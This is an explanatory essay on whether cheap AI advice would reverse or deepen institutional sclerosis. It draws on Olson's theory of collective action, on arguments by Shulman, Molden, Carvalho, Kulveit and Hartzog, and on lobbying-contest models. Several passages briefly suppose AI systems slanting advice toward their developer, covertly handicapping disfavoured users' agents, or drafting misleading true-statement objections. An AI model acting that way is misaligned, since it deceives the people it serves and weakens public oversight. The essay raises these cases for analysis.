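# Would AI advisors reverse or entrench institutional sclerosis in organizations and states?

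## What institutional sclerosis is and what an AI advisor could change

Institutional sclerosis is the loss of adaptability in a state or organization as protected interests, and the rules that serve them, accumulate. The theory comes from the American economist Mancur Olson (1932–1998). In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he explained why some groups organize to pursue a shared interest while others never do. He extended the explanation to whole countries in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). Counago and Spaves' blog post *Readings #4 (part 1)* (2008) reprints much of the chapter with the central argument.

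An AI advisor is an AI system that analyzes, forecasts, drafts and recommends for the person or group that makes the decision. Incumbents are the people, firms, agencies and groups that already hold a position or benefit under the present rules. They can ask an AI advisor how to keep it, and reformers can ask the same system how to take it away. No study has directly measured whether cheap, capable advice would on balance worsen institutional sclerosis or reduce it. Olson's theory helps show where to look for an effect, because it traces sclerosis to particular costs, and advice lowers only some of them.

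### Free-riding and the size of groups

Olson showed that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together on it, contrary to what social scientists before him commonly assumed. When a lobby wins a tariff, every firm in the industry gets the higher price, including the firms that paid nothing toward the campaign. A single firm's contribution rarely decides whether the campaign succeeds. A self-interested member therefore does best by free-riding, or enjoying a benefit the group has won without helping to pay for it. In a large group, this remains true even when every member agrees on the goal and how to reach it.

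A group member gains from paying the full cost of a shared benefit alone only if its own share of the benefit is worth more than that cost, which is less likely in a larger group. Suppose a tariff would bring an industry $10 million and the campaign for it costs $1 million. With two equal firms, each would gain $5 million, so either would pay for the campaign by itself. With a hundred equal firms, each would gain only $100,000, so none would pay for it alone. They could still split the bill, but they would have to find one another, bargain over shares and run some kind of office, and the total cost of organizing rises with the number of members. In very large groups, nobody pays because nobody notices if another member stops paying. In medium-sized groups, where members do notice, Olson thought the outcome was indeterminate.

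Olson explained the existence of large organizations by selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that reach only those who do, or do not, contribute. In an example retold by Econlib, the Illinois Farm Bureau attracted farmers with cheap car insurance and also lobbied for farm subsidies. Unions have used the closed shop, which makes membership a condition of employment. Olson (2008) observed in the dictionary entry *collective action* that such incentives are more easily available to people who are already well placed. The unemployed, for example, have no workplace to picket and no job from which to exclude a non-member. Olson concluded that, on the whole, collective action tends to favor the establishment.

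Sociologists have challenged the emphasis on size. Oliver (2014) pointed out that larger groups also have more resources and more people who might contribute. The disagreement matters for AI advice because easier organizing could help a large group a great deal if its main handicap is finding willing contributors, but much less if the handicap is each member's tiny share of the gain.

### From lobbies to slow growth

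Olson then applied to organizations within a country the reasoning he had applied to members within a group. If an organization whose members earn 1 percent of the national income campaigns to make the whole economy more efficient, it bears the full cost and its members receive about 1 percent of the gain. The campaign is worthwhile for them only if the country gains at least a hundred times what the campaign costs. If the organization campaigns for a larger share of existing income instead, its members keep the winnings and bear about 1 percent of any damage to the economy, so they benefit until the damage reaches a hundred times the winnings. Few groups therefore organize to promote growth, because everyone shares the benefit. Most organized groups become what Olson called distributional coalitions, which try to win a larger share of existing wealth for their members. They mainly engage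 in rent-seeking, which means spending resources to obtain or keep income that comes from rules or privilege rather than production.

The United States sugar program keeps domestic prices high partly by limiting supply. GAO's *Sugar Program* (2023), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, estimates that the program gives producers an extra $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion a year. Consumers lose more than producers gain, and GAO puts the net cost to the economy at around $1 billion a year. These figures imply that consumers lose very roughly $20 to $30 per household a year, too little to make lobbying against the program worthwhile for a household. They also imply that for each dollar producers gain, the economy loses some 40 to 70 cents beyond the transfer itself. By Olson's reasoning, producers would have reason to defend the program even if that loss were many times larger.

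Organized groups accumulate over time. Small groups overcome free-riding sooner than large ones, which need a capable leader and a lucky moment. The chapter on Counago and Spaves gives the example of the young Jimmy Hoffa, later a famous union leader, who called a strike in a Detroit warehouse on a hot day when a load of strawberries was about to spoil. Britain's first durable modern trade union dates from 1851, nearly a century after the Industrial Revolution began. Once a group has its selective incentives in place, it seldom dissolves, because its officers make their living from it. An association of horse-team drivers, for example, will switch to representing truck drivers.

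Olson drew nine implications from this reasoning. Three of them carry most of the weight:

- Implication 2: the longer a society stays stable within the same borders, the more lobbies and cartels it collects.
- Implication 4: on balance these groups make a society less efficient and poorer, and its politics more divisive.
- Implication 7: distributional coalitions slow the adoption of new technology and the movement of labor and capital to new uses, and so they slow growth.

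Delay is part of the mechanism behind implication 7. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) stresses Olson's point that coalitions decide more slowly than their member firms and individuals, because they must bargain internally and have crowded agendas. Heckelman's *Explaining the Rain* (2007) reviewed more than 50 works that test Olson's theory and found it generally, though not universally, supported.

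### Upheaval and encompassing organizations

If coalitions accumulate in stable periods, a catastrophe that destroys them should leave an economy freer to grow. Olson used this reasoning to explain the postwar "miracles" of Germany and Japan. He argued that dictatorship and then occupation had broken up their old interest groups, while Britain, long stable and never occupied, kept its own. But Heckelman notes that constant instability creates new opportunities for rent-seeking, so growth prospects are best in a country that has recently had an upheaval and is now expected to be stable.

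Britain then became an awkward case because, as Rosser points out in *The rise and decline of Mancur Olson's view*, Margaret Thatcher's governments broke the power of many interest groups through ordinary democratic politics just as Olson's book was appearing. Olson had allowed for gentler remedies. In Resources' *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed*, a short article for general readers, he recommended freer trade, which exposes protected groups to outside competition. He added that national leaders could repeal special-interest legislation if people came to accept his diagnosis. Better advice bears most obviously on repeal, which depends on people understanding what the rules cost them.

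An encompassing organization is a group so large a part of society that it bears much of any harm it does to the whole. In *An Appreciation of the Tests and Criticisms*, Olson (1986) calculated the incentives for a group whose members earn half the national income. Such a group receives half the gain from any improvement and loses from any redistribution that costs the country twice what its members win, so it has a reason to care about efficiency that the 1 percent group lacks. Sweden's large union and employer federations were the standard examples.

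### Departments, managers and their procedures

Olson came to think that encompassing organizations had a weakness in the narrower interests of the groups inside them. The car workers' branch of a national union gains from an unusually high wage in car plants even when the union's members as a whole lose. The union's leaders need the branches' votes, so they tend to give in to such demands. Olson cited the economist Assar Lindbeck's view that subsidies to Swedish shipyards, which the main union federation supported, served one part of its membership at the expense of the rest.

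The same arithmetic fits a department in a company or a ministry. Suppose an approval procedure costs a company $5 million a year in delay and justifies $1 million worth of jobs in the department that runs it. If the department's staff bear 2 percent of the company's losses, the procedure costs them $100,000 and secures them the jobs. They will defend it, and each of them may sincerely believe in it. The analogy is limited because a chief executive can close a department by order, which no one can do to a trade association, and a company that grows too rigid may go bankrupt. Self-interest is also only one source of rigidity. Theorists of structural inertia, an organization's tendency to change its core structure more slowly than its surroundings change, give reasons for it that would hold even if nobody had a job to protect.

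### Rules worth keeping

Many old rules and organized groups are useful. Rosser recounts that writers before Olson often regarded pressure groups as good for democracy and efficiency. Olson himself admitted exceptions. A farmers' lobby that wins the repeal of a tariff on farm machinery benefits both its members and the country. Groups also know things that officials don't. An association of wheelchair users can spot a badly designed ramp sooner than a planning office can.

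Harmful rules are hardest to identify when every rule has a decent reason. Marginal Revolution quotes the journalist Ezra Klein on parklets, the small seating areas that cafés build in parking spaces. Fire safety, access for disabled people and the transport agency's lost revenue are all fair concerns, but meeting all of them produces a result that nearly everyone dislikes. A rule can reasonably be counted as part of a harmful accumulation when its burden on others outweighs the value of its protection or information, and it survives because its beneficiaries defend it. Applying this test requires judging each case separately, because someone who only counts rules would record the loss of a good fire code as progress.

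### The costs an AI advisor could lower

An AI advisor mainly affects C in the condition F × V > C. It can lower the cost of a campaign, but it does not change F, the fraction of the gain that any one member receives.

Anyone who wants to change a rule first has to find out what it does, which takes effort. The sugar program's import limits are based on a method that uses 40-year-old data, and few shoppers have reason to find this out. An AI advisor could work out in minutes how such a rule affects prices and explain it to a consumer group or a legislator. It could also tell the growers which clause is worth most to them and which harmless-looking proposed amendment would hurt them.

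An AI advisor can also help reformers with drafting. To repeal a licensing rule, a reformer must find every statute and form that refers to it and write replacement text. The licensed trade can use the same kind of system to write objections, exemptions and a rival bill. The trade may have the easier task, because a change that must pass through several offices can be stopped at any one of them.

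Any group that fears free-riders has reason to monitor its members. Cartels fix prices more often than quantities, according to Marginal Revolution, because a rival's price is easier to observe than its output. An AI advisor could use shipping and sales records to track output too, which would help a cartel enforce its quotas. A competition authority could search the same records for signs of collusion, and a tenants' union could use similar tools to check which members have contributed as promised. Olson accepted that publicizing contributions can keep a joint effort from collapsing, but he knew of no group that had gone much further than improving information.

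Lower organizing costs could have the largest effect, but the direction of that effect is the hardest to predict. Olson included the costs of communicating, bargaining, and setting up and staffing a formal body. Patients with a rare disease, scattered across a country, could find one another and agree on a demand with little paid help. But they would still be tempted to free-ride, and software does not by itself supply a selective incentive, which established groups already have. If the unorganized benefit most, interests would be more evenly represented than Olson thought possible in any country. If the benefit goes mostly to narrow groups that were already close to organizing, coalitions that once took decades to form might take a few years, and the accumulation in implication 2 would speed up.

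The last difficulty is that a minister or chief executive usually learns what a department does from the department's own reports. An AI advisor with access to case files and budgets could show which approvals never change an outcome. But department heads often control those files, and they can use an AI advisor themselves to write more persuasive justifications. The minister or chief executive may also be the incumbent with the most to lose from change, in which case closer supervision exposes the junior staff who want it.

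Both sides can use all of these savings, so the net effect depends on who has the data, the money and the authority to act on advice. In a model of lobbying where each group's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, advice that doubles every group's effort leaves their chances unchanged. But research on earlier computers gives some reason to expect an uneven result, because it found that new information systems mostly strengthen whoever already controls the organization (the reinforcement finding).

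### Signs that would separate reversal from entrenchment

Olson expected coalitions to slow decisions, complicate regulation and keep resources in old uses. Signs that an AI advisor was reversing sclerosis would therefore include faster decisions, simpler regulation and resources moving to new uses.

| Sign | Reversal | Entrenchment | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules repealed | Rules with organized defenders go, and stay gone | New exemptions and special provisions outnumber repeals | Repeals of dead rules that nobody was defending |
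| Time to decide | Contested changes finish sooner | Reviews and objections grow longer | Faster approval of incumbents' own requests |
| Active groups | Unorganized interests appear; obsolete groups close | Narrow groups multiply and none closes | A raw count, which treats both alike |
| Entry of newcomers | New firms and outsiders win licenses, contracts and posts | The same holders keep them | Newcomers that incumbents own |
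| Money and staff | Budgets follow changed needs | Each department keeps its old share | Equal cuts across all departments |

No single row is enough to show whether an institution has become more or less sclerotic. A ministry that decides in half the time but grants licenses only to existing holders is protecting them more efficiently. The comparison also needs a record from before the AI advisor was introduced, because organizations that change easily may be the first to adopt one. An analyst who only compared adopters with the rest could then mistake that existing flexibility for an effect of the advisor.

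## The arguments that AI advisors would free institutions or harden them

Writers who have predicted how AI will change institutions mostly assume it will be very capable. They disagree more about what makes institutions rigid. Good advice should help if leaders and voters tolerate bad rules because they don't understand them, but if the rules survive because somebody profits from them, the advice may help the people who profit.

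### Shulman's case for better-informed leaders

The researcher Carl Shulman made a detailed case that AI advisors would reverse institutional sclerosis in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast 80,000 Hours. He was describing future advisors that forecast and analyze policy far better than human experts. Leaders, he argued, want results but cannot find enough trusted experts to check what every subordinate is doing, and AI advisors would supply as many as leaders needed. Officials lower down often avoid sensible risks for fear of blame, and would take more if they could point to advice that everyone knew to be honest. Voters could ask AI advisors which failures were the government's fault, so politicians would gain more from governing well.

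Shulman used COVID-19 as an example. He put the damage at more than $10 trillion and argued that prevention would have been worth $100 billion a year. That spending would pay for itself if it removed even a 1 percent yearly chance of such a loss. When the first patients appeared in Wuhan, local officials may have tried to keep the news from their superiors because a panic could hurt their careers. An AI advisor that read hospital reports and newspapers for the national leadership could have shown what was happening and how it might harm the regime. The local officials' own AI advisors would have told them to report the outbreak, and doing so would have protected them.

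The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention prevented others from testing for the virus while its own test was faulty and late. A president with a trusted AI advisor could have learned early that the agency was holding up testing, and how the delay would affect his chances of re-election. The advisor could also have listed the smaller obstacles to a vaccine, such as commissions that took the weekend off when they could have decided three days sooner.

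Shulman thought that Operation Warp Speed, the US program that paid for mass vaccine production before trials had ended, deserved at least ten times as much money. Officials held back partly because a useless vaccine would embarrass them, while nobody would clearly blame them for deaths that a bigger program might have prevented. Publicly known AI advice would change those incentives, because an official who rejected it and turned out to be wrong would look worse than one who had followed it.

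The pandemic suits this argument unusually well because it hurt almost everyone, including the president, who therefore had a personal interest in following accurate advice. With the US sugar program, accurate advice often conflicts with a leader's self-interest. An honest AI advisor might tell a legislator from a cane-growing district that the program is a net loss to the economy, and that voting against it would mean losing the seat. The first step of Shulman's argument therefore depends on the leader losing something from the rule in question, which is more often true of a president facing a slow agency than of a legislator facing a generous lobby.

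### Rivals with advisors of their own

Wiblin objected to Shulman that some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments that nobody can run, and that many people will distrust an AI advisor however good its record. He also argued that politics is about power as well as understanding. Democrats were less enthusiastic than Trump about getting a vaccine out before the 2020 election, and Wiblin suggested that they would have asked their own advisors how to slow it down.

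Shulman replied that some people already forecast better than others, so forecasting is a skill that AI could improve. On distrust, he said that leaders can use AI systems that their allies have built or audited, and can act on the advice without persuading anyone else to believe it. On power, he said that most people would be horrified by a party that deliberately made a pandemic worse, if they could tell it was happening. Such tactics work because voters blame the wrong side, as when legislators create gridlock and then campaign against it. He thought that if even 5 percent of voters took honest advice about who was to blame and switched sides as a result, the political effect could be enormous.

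A party that plans to obstruct can ask its AI advisor to help disguise the obstruction, so this last reply holds only if seeing through a disguise is easier than making one and enough voters bother to ask their own advisors. Cheap advice does make asking easier, even about policies that matter little to each household, such as the sugar program. But each voter has one vote to cover every issue, and few will base it on the sugar program.

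Shulman expected the applications of AI, taken together, to leave public understanding "much better or much worse", and his best guess was much better. It could get worse because people enjoy media that flatter their views, and cheap AI labor could produce thorough, attractive propaganda for positions that hardly any expert would defend. A ruling party could also score its officials' loyalty and use AI to raise the scores. Shulman said the Soviet Union collapsed because Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top while thinking the system was terrible in many ways. A party that used AI to shape or screen its future leaders might never produce another insider like Gorbachev who could change a closed system.

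### Molden and the income that complexity creates

Max Molden, in a 2026 essay for Econlib, applied Olson's theory directly to AI and expected money to matter more than knowledge. His example is German tax law, whose complexity creates steady work for tax consultants. The consultants lobby against simplification, as do the officials who oversee the system and the politicians who use it to hand out favors. If AI can handle the tax code at a fraction of the cost, the consultants lose their income and can no longer pay for lobbying.

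Molden then gave the best argument against his own prediction. Olson expected coalitions to resist any technology that threatened them, and the consultants could ask the government, citing data privacy or liability, to treat AI-prepared tax returns as invalid until a certified professional had reviewed and stamped them. A compulsory stamp could preserve much of the consultants' income even if AI did most of the work. For Molden's prediction to hold, AI therefore has to shrink that income before the consultants win such a requirement. He expected them to spend everything they had on a last lobbying effort. He concluded that AI gives reformers only a limited time to act, and that they must use it to rouse the wider public, the group that Olson thought hardest to organize.

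Even if the consultants lost, the tax code might not get simpler. Many tax breaks have beneficiaries who would defend them without the consultants' help. Cheap AI help would also make a complicated code easier to live with, so ordinary taxpayers would have less reason to demand a simple one. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) makes a similar point about regulation generally. It suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks, could make intricate regulation manageable. The number of rules could then keep growing while complaints about them fell.

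### States that no longer need their citizens

Arguments for entrenchment often begin with institutions' need for people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Governments need workers to pay taxes, police and soldiers to obey orders, and officials to carry out the law. Each of these groups can refuse, so rulers have to keep them reasonably content. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI does most of the work and taxes on AI profits supply most of the revenue, other governments will move toward the same position.

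Before that point, politicians might keep their formal authority while relying on AI advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Anyone who wanted to check this advice might need more AI to do it. Meanwhile, companies that profit from replacing workers could use their gains to influence policy in ways that increase those gains.

The argument depends on AI replacing people, not just advising them. A minister who asks an AI advisor about a statute still needs taxpayers and police officers, who can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues note that labor's share of US national income has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century, which roughly indicates how much dependence on people would have to disappear. They also accept that a state run largely by AI might offer better services and less petty corruption. Such a state could adapt quickly and still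 ignore most of its citizens, and an analyst who measured only the speed of decisions would count it as a reversal of sclerosis.

Olson claimed that upheaval clears away old coalitions. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and policing to let governments prevent serious unrest before it starts. If that happened, no upheaval would dislodge the coalitions in place at the time.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Olson's theory gives a reason to doubt that the process would be so smooth, because a badly sclerotic state might also be slow to hand control to AI.

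### The suppliers of AI as a new coalition

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, is more concerned with the companies that sell AI. He expects governments that want growth and fear falling behind China to exempt AI developers from rules on land use, energy, data and intellectual property. With lighter regulation and cheaper capital, the developers can buy other businesses and raise prices for customers that have already cut staff and reorganized around AI. They then spend part of the profit on lobbying, patronage and persuasion. As workers lose their jobs, income tax revenue falls, so the government has to make a tax deal with the AI companies and gives them a say in what it funds.

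The first step in this sequence resembles reform because it lifts old restrictions and allows someone to build a data center. But it lifts them only for one organized group, which then has reason to defend its exemption, much as sugar producers defend their quotas.

Carvalho presents all this as a worst case that depends on a few companies keeping control of the best models. He thought a milder outcome had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its inexpensive R1 model in January 2025. If anyone can run advanced AI cheaply, the developers have much less power to exploit. But profits might still concentrate among the companies that sell applications, or a government might restrict competition for security reasons. He also argued, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that elites who no longer needed workers would have less reason to support public education or democratic institutions.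 That danger would remain even in a competitive AI market.

Carvalho argued that a company that controls the leading models could handicap or misdirect the AI agents of people it disliked, and that the victims would find this hard to prove. Shulman raised a similar problem when he imagined a regulator asking ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and getting an answer that suited OpenAI.

### Dissent inside institutions

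Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, expect the damage to come from inside courts, universities, newspapers and agencies. In their account, an institution adapts because its members learn the work from one another, notice when a rule fits badly and argue about it. When AI takes over the work, the staff lose their skills and newcomers never acquire them. People have fewer occasions to question rules that AI applies automatically. Staff who deal mainly with AI also lose practice at settling differences with colleagues. The rules stay as they are because nobody is able to revise them.

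They give the example of an insurer that uses an AI filter to decide which medical bills to pay. The patient learns that the cost has gone up but probably not whether there was a good reason, so has little to dispute. They also cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile attack, which turned out to be a system error. They argue that an AI system has no career to risk, so its objection would not carry the same weight.

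Shulman is partly describing the same behavior as Hartzog and Silbey. Shulman wants officials to be able to shelter behind AI advice, while Hartzog and Silbey cite work on "ethics sinks", bureaucratic arrangements that leave nobody answerable for a decision. Such shelter frees officials who would otherwise block good decisions out of fear, but it also suits officials who would rather not think about bad ones.

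Hartzog and Silbey's argument requires both that staff defer to AI and that they questioned the rules before it arrived. Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, disputed the second premise in a January 2026 reply, whose abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. He objected that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with and seem to have in mind institutions as they ought to work. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026, found this objection somewhat beside the point. But he also thought that commitment to institutions and their rules had weakened well before AI, which he compared to an accelerant poured over a house already on fire.

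Perlman's question about the baseline matters a good deal for sclerosis. In an agency where nobody has challenged a procedure for twenty years, there is little dissent for AI to take away. An outsider with an AI advisor might be the first in a long time to ask what the procedure is for.

### Capacity to act on advice

Bullock and colleagues think the result will depend on who uses AI and how. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only where the state and society have roughly equal power. AI could strengthen state surveillance until citizens cannot resist, or strengthen private groups until the state cannot govern.

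Automated enforcement is one use of AI that could either harden institutions or free them. Tesla's self-driving software learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty intersections. This is illegal, but police can choose to overlook it. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall the software, holding it to a standard that would seem draconian if applied to people. If automated enforcement spread, old laws could become more rigid because officials could no longer adapt them to individual cases. It could also expose badly written laws and force legislators to fix them. Reform seems more likely where strict enforcement annoys a large and vocal group, such as drivers, than where it affects a few scattered small businesses.

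Bullock and colleagues also expect AI agents to make bargaining easier, which suggests a way to remove a protected rule without defeating its defenders. Since consumers lose more from the sugar program than producers gain, consumers could in principle pay the producers to give it up and still come out ahead. AI agents could work out the terms. But each consumer would be tempted to let others pay, so a legislature would probably have to pay on their behalf, and the producers would need some assurance that a later legislature would not stop the payments.

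Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, emphasizes the ability to carry out decisions. In *AI Meets the Cascade of Rigidity*, she writes that advanced democracies have lost state capacity, meaning a government's ability to achieve its policy goals, citing the botched response to COVID-19 and the failure to build green infrastructure. The cascade is the process by which a rule that allows some judgment at the top becomes stricter at each level below. If rules harden this way, an AI advisor that helps a minister write a flexible policy may change little. One that shows front-line staff how much freedom the law gives them might do more, unless their managers use it to write longer compliance manuals.

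A field evaluation cited by Bullock and colleagues shows that a well-informed government can still fail to act. A tax department had a model that identified fraudulent firms, and inspections confirmed that the firms did not exist. The department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the model's results. This counts against the view that ignorance is the main obstacle, although a more capable AI advisor might also have designed the missing process.

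### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Much depends on who gets good advice first. Shulman expects the leaders of powerful states to have it early, because people they trust can build or check the models for them. He is less confident about countries that lag in AI and about ordinary voters, who cannot inspect a model themselves. Carvalho expects the AI companies and their partners in government to keep the advantage unless models become cheap. Researchers could test these expectations with adoption records showing when trade associations, consumer groups, ministries and legislators began using comparable systems, and what private data each could supply. Even a short lead would matter if the first users could secure a lasting advantage, such as a rule requiring a professional's stamp.

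The arguments also depend on different kinds of honesty. An AI advisor can tell its user the truth and still help that user mislead everyone else. A leader who wants to check what subordinates say needs only an advisor that is honest with its user. An official who relies on advice for protection from blame and a voter who wants to know whom to blame both need advice that the public can trust. Shulman suggested that rival parties could each train models to predict accurately, and that observers could trust the answers on which the models agreed. Researchers can already put disputed factual questions to models from competing developers, although shared training data could lead the models to make the same mistakes. They can also ask each model to write a misleading objection for an interest group, using only true statements. If the models agree on the facts but still write the objection, public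 advice will be less of a check on incumbents than Shulman hoped.

The remaining question is whether ignorance or interest keeps bad rules in place. Shulman mostly blames ignorance and the fear of blame in the COVID-19 example, while Molden mostly blames interest. Olson's theory includes both. Researchers could test which matters more by choosing comparable rules, some with organized defenders and some without, and explaining to the people able to change them what harm the rules do. Both kinds of rule should change if ignorance is the main obstacle, but if interest is, the undefended rules should go while the defended ones stay, perhaps with better-written justifications. The tax department's experience suggests that some undefended rules may also survive because nobody has the job of removing them.

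## Models of lobbying and group formation when advice becomes cheap

If a bad rule survives because some people benefit from it, reformers have to defeat those people, and both sides can get cheap advice. Economists' classic models of such contests predate modern AI, but most include either the cost of effort or its effect. Changing that quantity shows what cheap advice would do if the rest of the model were true.

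### The lobbying contest

A lobbying contest is a model in which groups put effort into winning a prize, such as a license or a subsidy, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The economist Gordon Tullock set out the standard version in 1980. Effort might mean writing briefs, meeting officials or running advertisements, and the losers can't recover what they put in. Corchón notes in *The theory of contests* that the shares can also describe a compromise, in which a group that makes 60 percent of the effort gets 60 percent of the prize.

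Suppose n equal groups compete for a prize worth V, and each unit of effort costs c. A group that makes x units of effort, against S units from all its rivals together, expects to gain:

V × x / (x + S) − c × x

It adds effort until one more unit would raise its expected winnings by only as much as the unit costs, which happens when V × S / (x + S)² = c. Equal groups make equal efforts, so S is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Substituting these gives the amount that each group spends:

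c × x = V(n − 1) / n²

The unit cost does not appear on the right-hand side, so when briefs get cheaper, each group writes more of them and spends the same. With a prize of $100 and two groups, each spends $25 for an even chance of winning. If AI advisors halve the unit cost from $1 to 50 cents, each group makes 50 units of effort instead of 25 and still spends $25. The model leaves out the extra work for the official, who has twice as many briefs to read.

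This result holds only if the prize is fixed in size, everyone's costs fall equally, and the chance of winning depends on the ratio of efforts. Corchón also describes contests in which the chance of winning depends on the difference in effort. In such a contest, a group with 60 briefs against a rival's 40 would benefit if both doubled their output, because its lead would grow from 20 to 40. Equal access to cheap advice would then help whichever side was already ahead.

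Tullock's general version adds a number, ε, for how strongly the outcome responds to effort. The calculation above uses an ε of 1, and at 0 effort would make no difference. Total spending is ε × V(n − 1)/n, so with ε at one half the two groups would spend $12.50 each. An AI advisor working for the official could change ε. If it reduced ten thousand near-identical submissions to the three arguments they contained, sending more of them would achieve less, and groups would spend less on them. But if it also made the official better at spotting the stronger argument, groups would have reason to spend more on finding strong arguments.

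### When one side has better advice

Costs may fall more for one group than for another. In the last case below, one group's unit cost falls to a quarter of the other's, and the prize is again $100.

| Case | Unit cost | Effort | Spending | Chance of winning | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups, before | $1.00 | 25 | $25 | 50% | $25 |
| Equal groups, cost halved | $0.50 | 50 | $25 | 50% | $25 |
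| Unequal: favored group | $0.25 | 64 | $16 | 80% | $64 |
| Unequal: other group | $1.00 | 16 | $16 | 20% | $4 |

When one lobbying group gains a large advantage over another, the weaker group cuts its spending because an extra dollar barely improves its chances, and the stronger group can then spend less and still stay ahead. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) shows that two rivals can together spend an arbitrarily small share of the prize if they are unequal enough. Falling lobbying budgets are therefore poor evidence that a state is becoming less sclerotic, since they could also mean that one side has nearly given up.

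With three contenders, the weakest may do best to make no effort. Under Corchón's condition for taking part, this is true of a reformer facing two incumbents who want the same prize if the reformer's cost per unit of effort is at least twice theirs.

The contest itself doesn't favor incumbents. If the group with the cheap advice wants to repeal a rule, it wins 80 percent of the time. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues) gives a reason to expect fairly equal access. Human representatives charge a lot in disputes partly because the best of them are scarce, whereas anyone can copy software at almost no cost. But the paper also notes that an AI system may perform better with more computing power. Its price could then rise with the stakes, and richer groups could buy an advantage until extra computing stopped helping. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social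 Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) observes that the performance of one party's AI system depends on which systems the others have chosen. A lead from a better model may last only until the other side upgrades, while one from private records could last much longer.

Incumbents often have a further advantage because the old rule stays in place if nothing is done. Corchón models this as a contest in which equal efforts give unequal chances. Suppose an incumbent would win 80 percent of the time against a reformer who tried equally hard. If their costs are equal, both spend $16 and the incumbent wins 80 percent of the time. That figure doesn't change if cheaper advice lowers both sides' costs equally. It falls to 50 percent only if the reformer's unit cost is a quarter of the incumbent's.

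### How many groups take part

Before a group can lobby, it has to pay an entry cost, K, to learn the procedure, find an office and perhaps register. If n equal groups compete for a prize worth V, each can expect to gain V/n² after paying for its lobbying effort, so new groups keep joining until that gain falls to K. The number of groups is then the square root of V/K. With a prize of $100, cutting the entry cost from $4 to $1 raises the number of groups from five to ten. Total spending stays at $100, because spending on entry falls from $20 to $10 while spending on the contest rises from $80 to $90.

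This result comes from free entry, because groups keep joining as long as they can gain by it. In Corchón's version, K is the income a group gives up by lobbying instead of doing productive work. AI that made ordinary business more profitable would therefore keep some groups out. If it raised K from $1 to $4 and left the prize unchanged, the number of groups would fall from ten back to five.

Cheap entry may also bring in fewer amateurs than one might expect. Cornes and Hartley modeled groups that differ in efficiency and found that only the most efficient type enters once the entry cost is low enough. So many of them join that a less efficient group could not recover even a small entry fee. Their proof assumes an ample supply of efficient groups, which seems plausible for trade associations that can all hire the same lobbying firm. Visible spending can also understate the total cost. In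 their model, four equal groups spend 75 percent of the prize on lobbying, and entry costs bring the total to at least 91 percent.

When the number of competing groups rises from five to ten, each incumbent's chance of winning falls from 20 to 10 percent. This does not necessarily help reform, because the groups are competing to receive a privilege, and the privilege will survive no matter which group wins unless one of them is asking for its abolition.

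### From one member to a group

The contest model treats each group as a single actor, although Olson's main question was how groups come to act. In an industry of a hundred equal firms that would each gain $100,000 from a tariff, no firm would pay for a $1 million campaign alone, because the cost exceeds its own gain. If AI advice cut the cost to $10,000, any of them would. A landlord with $20,000 at stake in a zoning decision would also pay, as would a veterinary practice that stood to lose $15,000 a year to a new kind of clinic. A shopper who would save $30 a year from cheaper sugar still wouldn't. Interests with mid-sized stakes would start to lobby, while the most widely scattered ones would stay silent. Olson blamed roughly this pattern for sclerosis, though with fewer active groups.

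If the cost of a campaign fell from $1 million to $10,000, shoppers could fund it with $10 each from a thousand people instead of a hundred thousand. Software could find these people and charge them only if enough others signed up. Each shopper would still prefer that a thousand others paid, and in a country with more than 100 million households, hardly anyone could expect their $10 to make the difference. But some people give to causes for reasons other than personal profit, so the lower target may help more than self-interest alone would suggest.

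Lane and Ersson (1986), in *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth*, calculated the group size that would give members the greatest net benefit. This size grows as the cost of serving one more member falls. But people in a larger group have more reason to hide how much the benefit is worth to them, hoping others will pay. Lower organizing costs therefore make bigger groups worthwhile without making them easier to fund.

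The $10,000 figure also holds only if nobody opposes the change. It might be realistic for a campaign to remove an obsolete form that no one defends. But if sugar producers also had AI advisors, the shoppers would be in a lobbying contest, and the amount each side had to spend would depend on what was at stake and how strong the opposition was.

### Large groups against small ones

Olson expected large groups to make less total effort than small ones. Corchón shows that this depends on how a member's costs rise with effort and on whether the members have to divide the prize.

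If each unit of a member's effort costs the same as the last, only the amount each member has at stake matters, and the size of the group makes no difference. If a sugar grower stands to lose $300,000 and a shopper to gain $30, the growers will together make 10,000 times as much effort as the shoppers, however many shoppers there are. Reducing everyone's cost of effort by the same proportion doesn't change that ratio. Even if only the shoppers had AI advisors, and these cut their costs a hundredfold, the growers would still win about 99 percent of the time.

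A larger group has an advantage in lobbying when people find each additional hour harder to give. For example, two groups might lobby over a new law in which every member has the same amount at stake, with one group ten times as large as the other. If doubling a person's effort quadruples the burden, the larger group wins about 76 percent of the time, because its members can each do a little. If everyone has an AI advisor that drafts the fiftieth letter almost as easily as the first, so that doubling the effort only slightly more than doubles the burden, the larger group's chance drops to about 55 percent, because a few determined people can do work that used to take many. The small group does better still if the winners have to share a sum of money, since each of its members gets a bigger portion.

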